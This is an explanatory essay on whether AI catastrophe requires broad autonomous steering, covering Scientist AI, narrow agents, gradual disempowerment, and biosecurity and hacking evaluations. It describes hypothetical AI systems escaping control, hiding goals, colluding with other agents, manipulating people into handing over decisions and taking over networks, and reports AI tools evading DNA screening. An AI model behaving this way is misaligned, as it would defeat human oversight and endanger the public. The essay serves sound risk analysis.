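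The physical premise, that the world is easy to rearrange, matters even to people who reject the rest of the argument. Nielsen (2025), a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escaped control. This view drops the claim about human correction. It also implies that giving an AI the right goals would not be enough, because obedient systems would give the same power to whoever used them.

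How hard it is to rearrange the world also determines how much warning people would get before losing control of AI. If takeover requires abilities far beyond the human level, developers will probably see many weaker systems try and fail first, and can learn from those failures. But the first serious attempt could succeed if planning only slightly better than a person's is enough.

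## The case that danger needs autonomy as well, and that autonomy can be left out

Some researchers agree that a broadly capable AI could take control from people, but they think it becomes dangerous only when it also acts on its own. They therefore don't think people have to give up broadly capable AI. An AI that answers questions about cancer, while doctors decide what to do with the answers, might provide much of what people want from an AI that sets out to cure cancer by itself. This view depends on whether the danger requires autonomy and whether developers can build broad capability without it.

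### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, takes the letters of "AGI", which usually stand for artificial general intelligence, and reads them as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre, a physicist, uses autonomy for independence of action, generality for breadth of scope and the ability to adapt, and intelligence for competence at cognitive tasks. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems with a great deal of all three, a combination that he found only in humans when he wrote in March 2025. Four of his examples show how the classification works:

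| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |

A personal assistant of modest ability would be autonomous and general, while a passive system that answered expert questions in any field would be general and highly capable.

AlphaGo's place in the table is debatable. Nobody approves its moves during a game, so it acts without a person choosing the steps. Aguirre describes it as narrow and very controllable, and it is controllable largely because it can only make moves on a board. His "autonomy" therefore covers both who chooses the actions and what those actions can affect.

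Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, so developers would have to pay even if nobody could show they were at fault. Systems that lack one of the properties would get lighter treatment, except in especially risky uses. He writes that an AI with expert knowledge of virology, for example, should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. The combination of all three properties may be necessary for people to lose control of an AI, but Aguirre doesn't think it is necessary for every serious danger.

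Aguirre believes that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping short of the combination. Nuclear physics already has human experts, who need better tools more than they need an artificial colleague. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for the language model GPT-4. Aguirre accepts that cures would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost". Narrow design also has limits. He notes that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough to be safe, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

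### How a Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. It claims that people could lose control of an AI only if it had all three. Someone with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent and still be unable to act on the world. The paper proposes a design called Scientist AI, which would have no goals and could only report probabilities, while its intelligence could keep growing. Developers could instead train a capable system and just withhold tools, but somebody else might supply them later.

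Bengio and his co-authors call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A program that labels photographs has no goal in this sense if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its developers arbitrarily give cats twice as much weight as dogs.

Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model, which generates theories about what causes what and weighs them against the data. If L(T) is the length of theory T in bits and D is the data, then

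P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T).

A theory gains weight by making the data likely and loses it by being long, at the same rate per bit as environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure. The second part is an inference machine. Given a question X and a possible answer Y, it averages over the theories instead of picking one:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one is three bits longer and so has an eighth of the other's weight. The chance that a new drug is harmful is 1 per cent under the shorter theory and 90 per cent under the longer one. The weighted average is 8/9 × 0.01 + 1/9 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent. A system that used only the shorter theory would report 1 per cent, and a doctor might well approve the drug. Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training often produces this kind of overconfidence, because it doesn't reward a system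 for continuing to consider several explanations.

No computer could add up every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum. Bengio and his co-authors hope that a compact world model could generate most of the network's training examples. AlphaGo learned in a similar way. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, and although perfect play is beyond any computer, AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules.

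The design also separates what people write from what is true. A language model trained on the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would treat the sentence's truth and the writer's motives as possible reasons someone wrote it, and estimate the probability that it is true.

### Why it should have no goals

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for the results of its actions, so the system can earn more reward by changing the world. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data and could improve its score only by changing its own internal settings. Because each question would have one correct probability, the system could not choose an answer for its effects. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

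The theories might still contain hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues answer that a goal takes extra bits to describe. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and planning a takeover would use up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This is a good argument against a hidden goal that doesn't help explain the data, but Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research. Their guarantee is also limited to the claim that the answers should approach the correct probabilities as computing power grows. Any real network will stop short of them, and the guarantee doesn't establish how harmful the remaining errors could be.

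Forecasts that make themselves true pose a different problem. Suppose an AI's published forecast of a 95 per cent chance that a bank will fail would lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure, while a forecast of 5 per cent would keep them calm and the bank would survive. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the AI publishes, and a system that only predicts would in effect be choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues would ask the AI about an imaginary world in which nobody reads its answer. That restores a single correct probability, but for a world slightly different from the one in which people use the forecast.

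### Narrow agents and bounded services

Developers could also limit an AI's intelligence to one field and allow it some autonomy there. Bengio and his co-authors think such a system is unlikely to escape human control, because a program that detects cancer in scans lacks the general knowledge it would need to escape. They suggest using a broad AI without goals to generate the specialist's training data, which would cover a single domain and leave out areas such as persuasion and hacking. The specialist could be superhuman at its job, but they believe it still couldn't escape by itself.

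Bengio and colleagues add "by itself" because narrow agents could collude. An agent good at finding software flaws and another good at persuading people might together do what neither could do alone. They could cooperate without being programmed to, if each could reach its own goal more easily by working with the other at people's expense. A narrow agent might also find a way to build a more capable version of itself. The researchers raise these as possibilities and haven't observed them. Collusion also seems to require that each agent recognise a useful partner, which a very narrow one might not. Still, testing agents one at a time wouldn't rule out collusion, and some companies expect to deploy billions of them.

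Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, took the idea of specialisation further in a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He pictured broad ability as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job. In drug development, one service might propose molecules, another predict which are toxic, and a third design a trial. Each would finish its task and stop, and none would have a long-term plan. Together, the services could do almost anything people ask of a general AI, including building new services.

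Aguirre cites Drexler's model to support his own proposal for composite systems, in which only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. People would be able to follow the communication between the parts. He admits that AI systems could communicate more efficiently in ways people can't understand, but thinks human understanding should come first.

Whether such a collection is safe depends on what connects the services. Drexler's services could be the parts of the machine in *Steering systems*, which steers outcomes once a program runs those parts in a loop. If people read each result and decide what to request next, they still do the long-range planning. If a program does this instead, the collection has a single long-term planner, even though no one built it as a unit.

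### Can prediction come without steering?

Yudkowsky and Soares also use their point that prediction can require experiments, and therefore steering, to answer anyone who hopes for a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they extend the point to thought. A mind has to decide which thoughts to think, in what order and with which tools, and they count these decisions as steering even when people make them unconsciously.

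This is probably right about thinking, but steering a calculation differs from steering the world. Stockfish selects which lines of play to examine, but it does nothing to obtain a faster computer. A predictor that organises its own reasoning is dangerous only if it can also improve its predictions by acting outside the machine and something in its training has led it to do so. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent both of these conditions.

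Their system would also propose experiments for people to carry out. It would draw a theory from the world model, generate a possible experiment, simulate the result and calculate how much that result would narrow down the theories. With two equally likely theories, an experiment provides no information if both predict the same result, and one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty, because either outcome would then eliminate one theory. A network trained on many such simulations would propose the more informative experiments more often.

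In this arrangement, people do most of the steering that science requires. When the magnets turn out to be too weak, a person has to notice, buy stronger ones and ask the system again. The design was supposed to exclude goal-directedness, which Bengio and his co-authors define as having a preference among outcomes, but it brings a little back because the generator favours informative results. They recognise that the generator might propose tampering with the source of its information, and would exclude such plans from the experiments it may consider.

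Much of the progress in AI's ability to steer outcomes seems to have come from work that companies did on purpose, such as training models to act as agents, so better prediction might bring only a little extra steering. Companies could aim for systems that combine evidence far better than people do but are at most human-level in other respects and don't plan far ahead. Such a system might forecast which safety methods will work, which is a narrower job than inventing nuclear physics. This argument relies on an impression of recent trends, though, and those trends might not continue to superhuman levels.

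Aguirre's proposal requires that autonomy, generality and intelligence be separable, but he is less sure that they are. He writes that pushing hard on any one of them tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He thinks the language models of the early 2020s behaved like tools partly by design but largely because they weren't competent enough for anyone to trust them with complex actions. If he is right, their passivity is weak evidence that a much more capable model would also be passive. He suggests deliberately training systems to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be much less useful, since people usually consult experts when they have to decide what to do.

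### Scientist AI since 2025

Bengio has grown more confident since the proposal appeared. He told Fortune (2026) that his work at LawZero, the nonprofit he set up to develop Scientist AI, had made him "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

The fullest support for this is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, argues separately that the system's predictions would be accurate and that its deployed outputs would be safe. Both arguments rely on honesty, which the team defines as being calibrated, fair and non-strategic. An honest answer depends on the prior, the class of models and the data, and never on the answer's consequences. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) advertises a "formal safety case", but *Safety from Honesty* calls its own arguments "semi-formal".

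Their main condition is that training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers may not choose one version of the predictor over another because of what happened after people used its predictions. A company that tried two versions on the public and kept the one that brought in more customers would break this rule, even if nobody there wanted the AI to influence anyone.

The newer design also treats self-fulfilling forecasts differently. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), it separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, which decides what people see. The Predictor answers questions of the form "what would happen if this forecast were published?", each of which has one correct answer. In the bank example, it could report that the bank would fail if the published forecast were 95 per cent and survive if it were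 5 per cent. The Scaffold still has to choose which forecast to publish, but Bengio's team want it to follow criteria that people have written down in advance and can audit.

There is less evidence from working systems. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks generated causal theories and sampled them in roughly the right proportions. Each theory covered a single domain and was short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models, and the proposal leaves open whether the methods will scale. In July, Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, still described LawZero's leaders as people who "hope to create a safe model of AI". The complete design has not yet been built, so the case for it still rests mostly on argument.

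### Putting autonomy back in

A finished Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent. Max H points out that a little connecting code can do this to a language model, and Bengio and colleagues make the same point about their own design. A user could write a program that repeatedly queries the predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and includes the result in the next query. The predictor would be unchanged, but the system around it would have a goal, a memory and a larger action set. So even if developers leave autonomy out of a model, other people can add it to the systems they build from the model.

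People would have strong reasons to add autonomy to an AI that lacked it, because waiting for human approval slows the work. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, the AI needs a minute for each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one. The job takes 1,100 minutes with checks and 100 without, so a firm that drops them finishes 11 times as fast. If a newer model needs only six seconds a step, the job takes 1,010 minutes with checks and 10 without, so the firm finishes 101 times as fast by dropping them. The relative speedup from removing human approval therefore grows as AI gets faster.

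Bengio and his co-authors expect commercial and military competition to favour more autonomous systems. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would have a present value of about 10 quadrillion dollars, and they see global coordination as the only way out of the race. The strict liability that Aguirre proposes would counter this pressure by making the most autonomous systems expensive to own, if governments adopted and enforced it.

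Scientist AI might still be useful in a world full of agents. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) describes LawZero's plan to run it alongside an autonomous agent, where it would block any action that seems too likely to cause harm. It would consider several readings of a safety rule and could reject an action even if only some of them forbid it. Bengio and colleagues say Scientist AI must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so developers would have to improve it as fast as others improve their agents. Bengio and colleagues would also use a second copy to screen questions put to the first, but whoever controls the system could switch off the second copy.

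Some harmful uses don't require anyone to make the AI autonomous. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Scientist AI to help design a bioweapon. If that user then builds and releases the weapon, the AI has been misused without any loss of control.

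## The case that catastrophe needs no broad steerer

If an AI supplies the one skill someone lacks to make a weapon, that person can do the broad steering, and many people could die. A catastrophe might also happen without anyone aiming at it. Companies and governments could hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people had little influence over their own future.

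Both arguments deny that broad steering is necessary for an AI catastrophe.

### Biological skill

Specialised design tools are the clearest case of narrow skill. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new drugs, reported that they had taken software that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them instead. Within six hours it generated 40,000, including known nerve agents that were absent from its training data. The researchers made none of them. To turn one of these molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to produce, store and deliver the substance, which software of this kind can't do.

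Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer's sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism or toxin. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard by using AI tools to design altered versions of dangerous proteins, and some of the screening software missed many of them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. This study also took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

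Making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, not just knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had a well-equipped laboratory but no teacher or protocols. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their questions.

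Only nine people completed the three central tasks: 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. A larger share of the AI group reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The AI models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when a task needed exact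 answers. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virus-makers in two months. The trial didn't cover later models, trained biologists or well-funded groups. A small improvement could also matter if enough people tried. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. On average one will succeed, and if AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, the average rises to 1.42. The extra danger then depends largely on how many people try, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

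### Skill at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps. The best single run by any model it had tested up to February 2026 completed 22 steps. In April the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would have been a harder target.

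Mythos Preview and the other leading models that the institute tests are general models, so this result doesn't prove that one narrow skill has become dangerous. To get through 32 steps, a model has to plan, notice that an approach has failed and find another, which is steering over a fairly long horizon within one domain. The test therefore can't separate the danger of hacking skill from the danger of a general ability to overcome obstacles. The Hong trial has the same problem, because its chatbots were also general models. A cleaner experiment would give one group of people a specialised tool that only finds software flaws and another a general agent, then compare how far each group gets with the same target.

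Old-fashioned computer worms are a better example of narrow skill. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, caused about ten billion dollars in damage, according to American officials. A narrow program can therefore do enormous economic harm, but few people would consider that harm comparable to a pandemic.

### What the official thresholds assume

AI companies and legislators have mostly decided skill by skill which abilities call for precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate levels for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, which assumes a human who wants to make one. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the higher "Critical" level if it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended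 targets, given only a high-level goal. That ability is close to broad steering but confined to one field. The framework sets no level for long-range autonomy, which it lists only as a subject for research.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with new ones. It also treats automated AI research and harmful conduct by the model itself as dangers. Both companies therefore plan for catastrophes steered by a person as well as those steered by an AI.

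California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The routes it lists include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if the model never acts on its own. They also include a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

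But the same law applies only to models that their developers designed for general use and trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act also uses a test of generality, applying its rules for general-purpose models to those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Guidelines from the European Commission suggest looking for more than 10²³ operations of training and the ability to produce text, speech, images or video. The rules exclude a model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather, however much computation its training used. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

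A tool that only designs proteins would probably fall outside these rules, however dangerous its designs. The laws thus regulate models based on their breadth, even where the harm described in the law requires only one skill. This may be a practical choice, since a few companies make the largest general models while thousands of laboratories make small scientific ones. The laws' focus on breadth is therefore weak evidence that narrow tools are safe. Aguirre suggests stricter rules for expert virology systems, even narrow and passive ones, which would cover part of the gap.

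### How people could lose influence without a takeover

The other argument doesn't need an attacker. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people to run. People control them explicitly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because somebody has to do the work. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of control weaken.

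A company replaces workers with AI when AI is cheaper or better, because its managers gain by doing so and may lose business to rivals if they refuse. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, so what workers want to buy has less influence on what companies produce. People may also lose their role in economic decisions, because waiting for a manager to understand every choice slows a company down. Companies could come to produce more for each other and the machines they run than for households.

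AI could also change culture without anyone steering it. People have always written the songs and arguments that spread, and ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with them. AI systems can produce far more material than people can and adjust it to each reader's weaknesses. If companies keep whatever material holds attention, the ideas that spread will be those that do well among AI systems and distracted readers, whatever their effect on society.

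The state shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would ruin it, so it has to pay attention to workers. If AI companies later supply 95 per cent of the revenue and wages only 5 per cent, a strike becomes a nuisance. Rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources instead of from taxing their citizens, are a partial precedent. AI could also replace officials, police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders. The result might be a state with an efficient bureaucracy, where elections continue but make little difference.

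These changes could reinforce one another. Rich AI-run companies could pay for favourable laws, those laws could increase automation, and AI-written media could make the process seem normal. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that disempowerment could become global and permanent, and might lead to extinction because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish. They add that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, since every system might be doing what its owner asked.

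*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents, with no single defining event. In its flowchart, AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford basic necessities. Testing one model's safety before release would be the wrong precaution against such a danger. Most precautions would have to concern how society uses AI and how people support themselves.

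### Decisions that machines make better

A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion without describing any institutions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), whose main author is Katja Grace, starts from the claim that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions, so people will hand most of the important decisions to them. People will then lose control of the future, and a future they don't control will be bad by human standards. The argument also has AI systems manipulating their way into decisions that nobody gave them. That step involves steering, but the conclusion could follow without it.

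This could happen even if the machines are no wiser than people. AI Impacts notes that being faster or cheaper might be enough. A bank might prefer a program that makes slightly worse decisions than a loan officer but costs a thousandth as much.

The main objection is that owning superior software doesn't usually disempower anyone, even when the software makes many decisions. A navigation program picks every turn, but the driver still decides where to go. Chin and colleagues make a related argument that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even if it doesn't directly control AI systems. An airline passenger, for example, can't fly the plane but still has a good deal of control over where she lands.

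This objection is persuasive when the owner can tell whether the result is any good. A driver notices if the car arrives in the wrong town, but a citizen may never find out that a different economic policy would have been better for her. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines how a system that can only give advice becomes, in effect, an actor as its user stops checking its recommendations. Someone who questions nine recommendations in ten in January, and one in ten by December, has handed over most of her decisions even if the software never changed. Testing at launch whether any single answer can do much harm will miss this. The paper concludes that the dangerous capability is persistence, not intelligence.

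This is awkward for designs such as Scientist AI, which rely on people to read the forecasts and decide what to do. Such a system's influence can grow through its users' habits, even if it has no goal and keeps no memory of earlier questions.

### An argument without agents

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, has made a case for concern about AI that doesn't rely on agency, goals or consequential reasoning. He observes that every powerful system so far has had people as working parts. A court can't summon anyone without judges and clerks, and a search engine depends on the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover can do some things on Mars without human help, but it influences the future only through the people who collect and use its data. AI may be the first technology to have long-term power over the world without needing people as parts.

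This matters because people can't yet redesign human minds by trial and error, as they can aeroplanes and cookware. The makers of a powerful system with no human parts could keep improving every component, and its power might grow over years or decades. Flint expects people to use such systems, as they usually do with anything that gives them influence. Humanity would then gain power quickly, at least for a time, whether or not it later lost that power to machines. He thinks existential risk has grown over the past few thousand years because humans gained power that they coordinate badly, so he expects a rapid gain to increase the risk further. He compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and the ability to remake the physical world.

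A commenter objected that this history contains very few relevant cases, because nobody before 1945 thought that any technology threatened human survival, and only nuclear and biological weapons might qualify since then. The commenter added that many other inventions have reduced the danger by giving people more ways to cope with threats such as a meteor impact. Counting Michael Faraday's work on electricity as a step towards catastrophe assumes that AI will cause one, which is the point in dispute. Flint replied that there are no past existential catastrophes to count, and that one has to judge how close a badly coordinated humanity is coming to disaster.

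I think most readers would agree that the commenter is right about the trend if it is meant to serve as data. Flint's observation about human parts doesn't depend on the trend. It identifies what would be new about AI without any claim about what AI wants, and it supports the argument from gradual disempowerment, which also begins with people disappearing from the systems they depend on. It doesn't establish how bad the outcome would be.

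### Would people notice and resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these accounts leave society out. He accepts that they contain feedback, but only the kind that makes things worse. Real societies also push back. If AI puts millions of people out of work, some will found parties, strike or sue, and governments may change course long before anyone loses the vote. People also respond to what they expect, so a widespread belief that machines are about to take over could cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", while the machines are still fairly weak.

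His criticism makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it raises the chance of a good outcome by less, because resistance can fail or turn into a major conflict. The criticism also holds only while people have leverage, such as the ability to strike when employers need workers, and the worry is that employers will eventually stop needing them.

Several commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a LessWrong post about the same argument, expected power to concentrate in a few human hands and doubted that humans would lose it altogether. One pointed out that shareholders already know little about the companies they own yet still receive the profits, and presumably would continue to if AI ran those companies. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by opposing a system that let everyone starve. A co-author of the paper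 replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the usual protections failing completely, and that the process would also make an AI takeover more likely.

Another reply is that if each person had an AI that followed their wishes and gave honest advice, they could ask it whether things were going wrong and what to do about it. But an AI that serves people's wishes also serves their wish not to cause trouble or question a cherished belief. A commenter's "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't create wisdom from nothing. Developers could build AI that makes people wiser, but it would then be deliberately changing its users' minds, which is close to what people feared AI would do.

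*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a more formal reason to doubt that institutions will protect people. Let D be the AI's dependence on humans, C the cost to it of a conflict, and S the share of resources that humans need. The AI's own interests protect people only while

D + C > S.

Suppose D is 0.05, C is 0.03 and S is 0.02, all as shares of total output. The AI then has reason to keep the peace. If D falls to zero and C to 0.01, it no longer does. Economic growth helps by making S smaller, but an AI that doesn't care about people still has no reason to satisfy them once it has nothing to gain or fear from them. The paper grants that laws would protect people if those laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage.

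This result applies to an AI that wants the resources people have and can bargain or fight for them, so it assumes much of the steering that the displacement argument was meant to do without. Human greed and competition can drive at least the early stages of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is much less clear whether they can drive it to extinction without some system that prefers other uses for people's food and land.

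### Recovery and irreversible harm

Those who think the danger lies in broad steering reply to both arguments that people have recovered from wars, plagues and badly run economies, and should recover from misuse and drift as well, unless something works against the recovery. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares AI with oil spills and nuclear contamination, which are hard to clean up but, unlike an AI that pursued its own goals, don't resist the people cleaning them up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same contrast between AI and other technologies in general.

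The milder cases above fit this reply. Software makers patched the DNA screening software after researchers showed them its weakness, and companies restored their networks after NotPetya. Neither the proteins nor the worm could devise a way around these measures.

An example with invented numbers shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose misuse has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that disaster would have a 1 per cent chance of being permanent. Suppose a hostile steerer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but that disaster would have a 50 per cent chance of being permanent. The risk of permanent disaster is then 0.1 per cent from misuse and 1 per cent from the steerer. Someone who accepts these numbers will worry more about the steerer if they care mostly about permanent loss, and more about misuse if they care about any disaster.

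Extinction is the obvious test, because it is permanent even if nothing acts to prevent recovery. A narrow tool could in principle cause it. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists both engineered biology and AI among the new threats to civilisation and says that extinction cannot be excluded. But killing everyone is much harder than killing a great many people. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many in places that are hard to reach.

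In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works on national security, concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, gain control of key physical systems, either persuade people to help it or hide what it was doing, and survive without human support. An AI that met these conditions would be a broad steerer. The conditions don't rule out human attackers who do the persuading and hiding themselves, although very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves.

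Epidemics are a harder case for the reply, because a pathogen obstructs recovery without steering towards anything. It copies itself, and variants that escape people's immunity spread further than those that don't. A pathogen would still be less dangerous than a capable opponent, because it can't foresee a vaccine or sabotage the factory that makes it, and people can prepare for variants that don't exist yet. But even without an opponent steering the epidemic, people might not recover.

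A disaster can also be a catastrophe even if humanity recovers from it. If an attack killed a hundred million people and the survivors rebuilt their cities in fifty years, the steering view could count it as a disaster from which humanity recovered, but rebuilding would not undo the deaths. It remains unclear whether human attackers with a narrow tool could kill that many people. The Hong trial gives some reassurance about beginners using the chatbots of 2025, but almost none about experts with better tools. In *Steering systems*, Max H assumes from the start that what a powerful steerer would do is irreversible, so the essay can't settle whether other harms are easier to reverse.

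Gradual disempowerment poses a different problem for the reply. A company that hired people back would have higher costs than its competitors. A government that replaced its AI advisers with slower human ones might fall behind its neighbours. Companies and governments that kept their AI would be protecting their own positions, not trying to keep humanity powerless, but together they would make recovery difficult. Ordinary competition could therefore have some of the effects that the steering view expects from a hostile AI.

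Laws can restrain competition, as bans on child labour do, and competitors don't usually invent new ways to stop voters from passing such laws on the scale that a superintelligence might. But people have to act while they can still run things themselves. A hospital that handed all its surgery to machines could go back to human surgeons while some were still practising, but forty years later nobody would be left to teach new ones.

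## The case that long-range steering gains little from more intelligence

The arguments for an AI takeover assume that a machine much cleverer than people would also be much better at steering the world over years or decades. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman dispute that assumption in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. But they doubt that it would be much better at running a company or a country, because the world becomes unpredictable over long periods and extra intelligence can't do much about that. Their argument concerns only loss of control, and they think the danger of people misusing AI is real.

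### Two hypotheses about loss of control

Barak and Edelman distinguish goals by how soon anyone can judge the work. Designing a bridge has a short horizon because engineers can test the design before they build it, even though the bridge may have to stand for a century. Maximising a company's value over the next decade has a long horizon because nobody can confidently assess the strategy until the company has tried it. Short-horizon AI can still act on its own, for example by driving cars or trading shares, so it is much less restricted than Bengio's Scientist AI.

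They argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses are both true:

1. A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

By "powerful" they mean far more capable than people today in many fields, whatever resources the AI has. They accept for the sake of argument that someone could build a successful long-horizon AI, and criticize the second hypothesis.

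The second hypothesis matters because people facing a rogue AI would by then have short-horizon AIs to write secure software, look for intruders and check plans. Barak and Edelman suggest imagining two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. A chess match between a person and a machine is a misleading comparison because the person isn't allowed a computer.

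Some invented numbers show why this changes the result. Suppose a firm's output is the quality of its engineering multiplied by the quality of its strategy, and that AI makes engineering ten times better and strategy 1.2 times better. A firm with AI in both roles then produces twelve times as much as a firm without AI, but only 20 per cent more than one with AI engineers and a human chief executive.

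Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that people might not be able to rely on their AI tools. If AI is superhuman at short tasks, people will need AI systems to contain other AI systems, and a fault common to most of them could lead the defending systems to join the attacking ones. That could happen only if the defending systems also had long-term goals. Christiano thinks training could produce such goals by accident. Barak and Edelman argue that it probably wouldn't, based on three further claims about training.

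### The AI adviser and the AI CEO

Barak and Edelman describe two ways to use AI for strategy. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation in terms of something people can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could see whether the share went up. An AI CEO chooses a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company follows it to the end.

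An AI CEO's plan may be like a chess program's queen sacrifice, justified only because the program has a good move against every reply, and another against every reply after that. With 30 legal moves in each position, five moves by each side give 30¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 590 trillion. No board of directors could check a business plan that depended on so many possibilities. Barak and Edelman think such plans would also work badly, because a real company faces events that aren't among the possibilities the AI considered.

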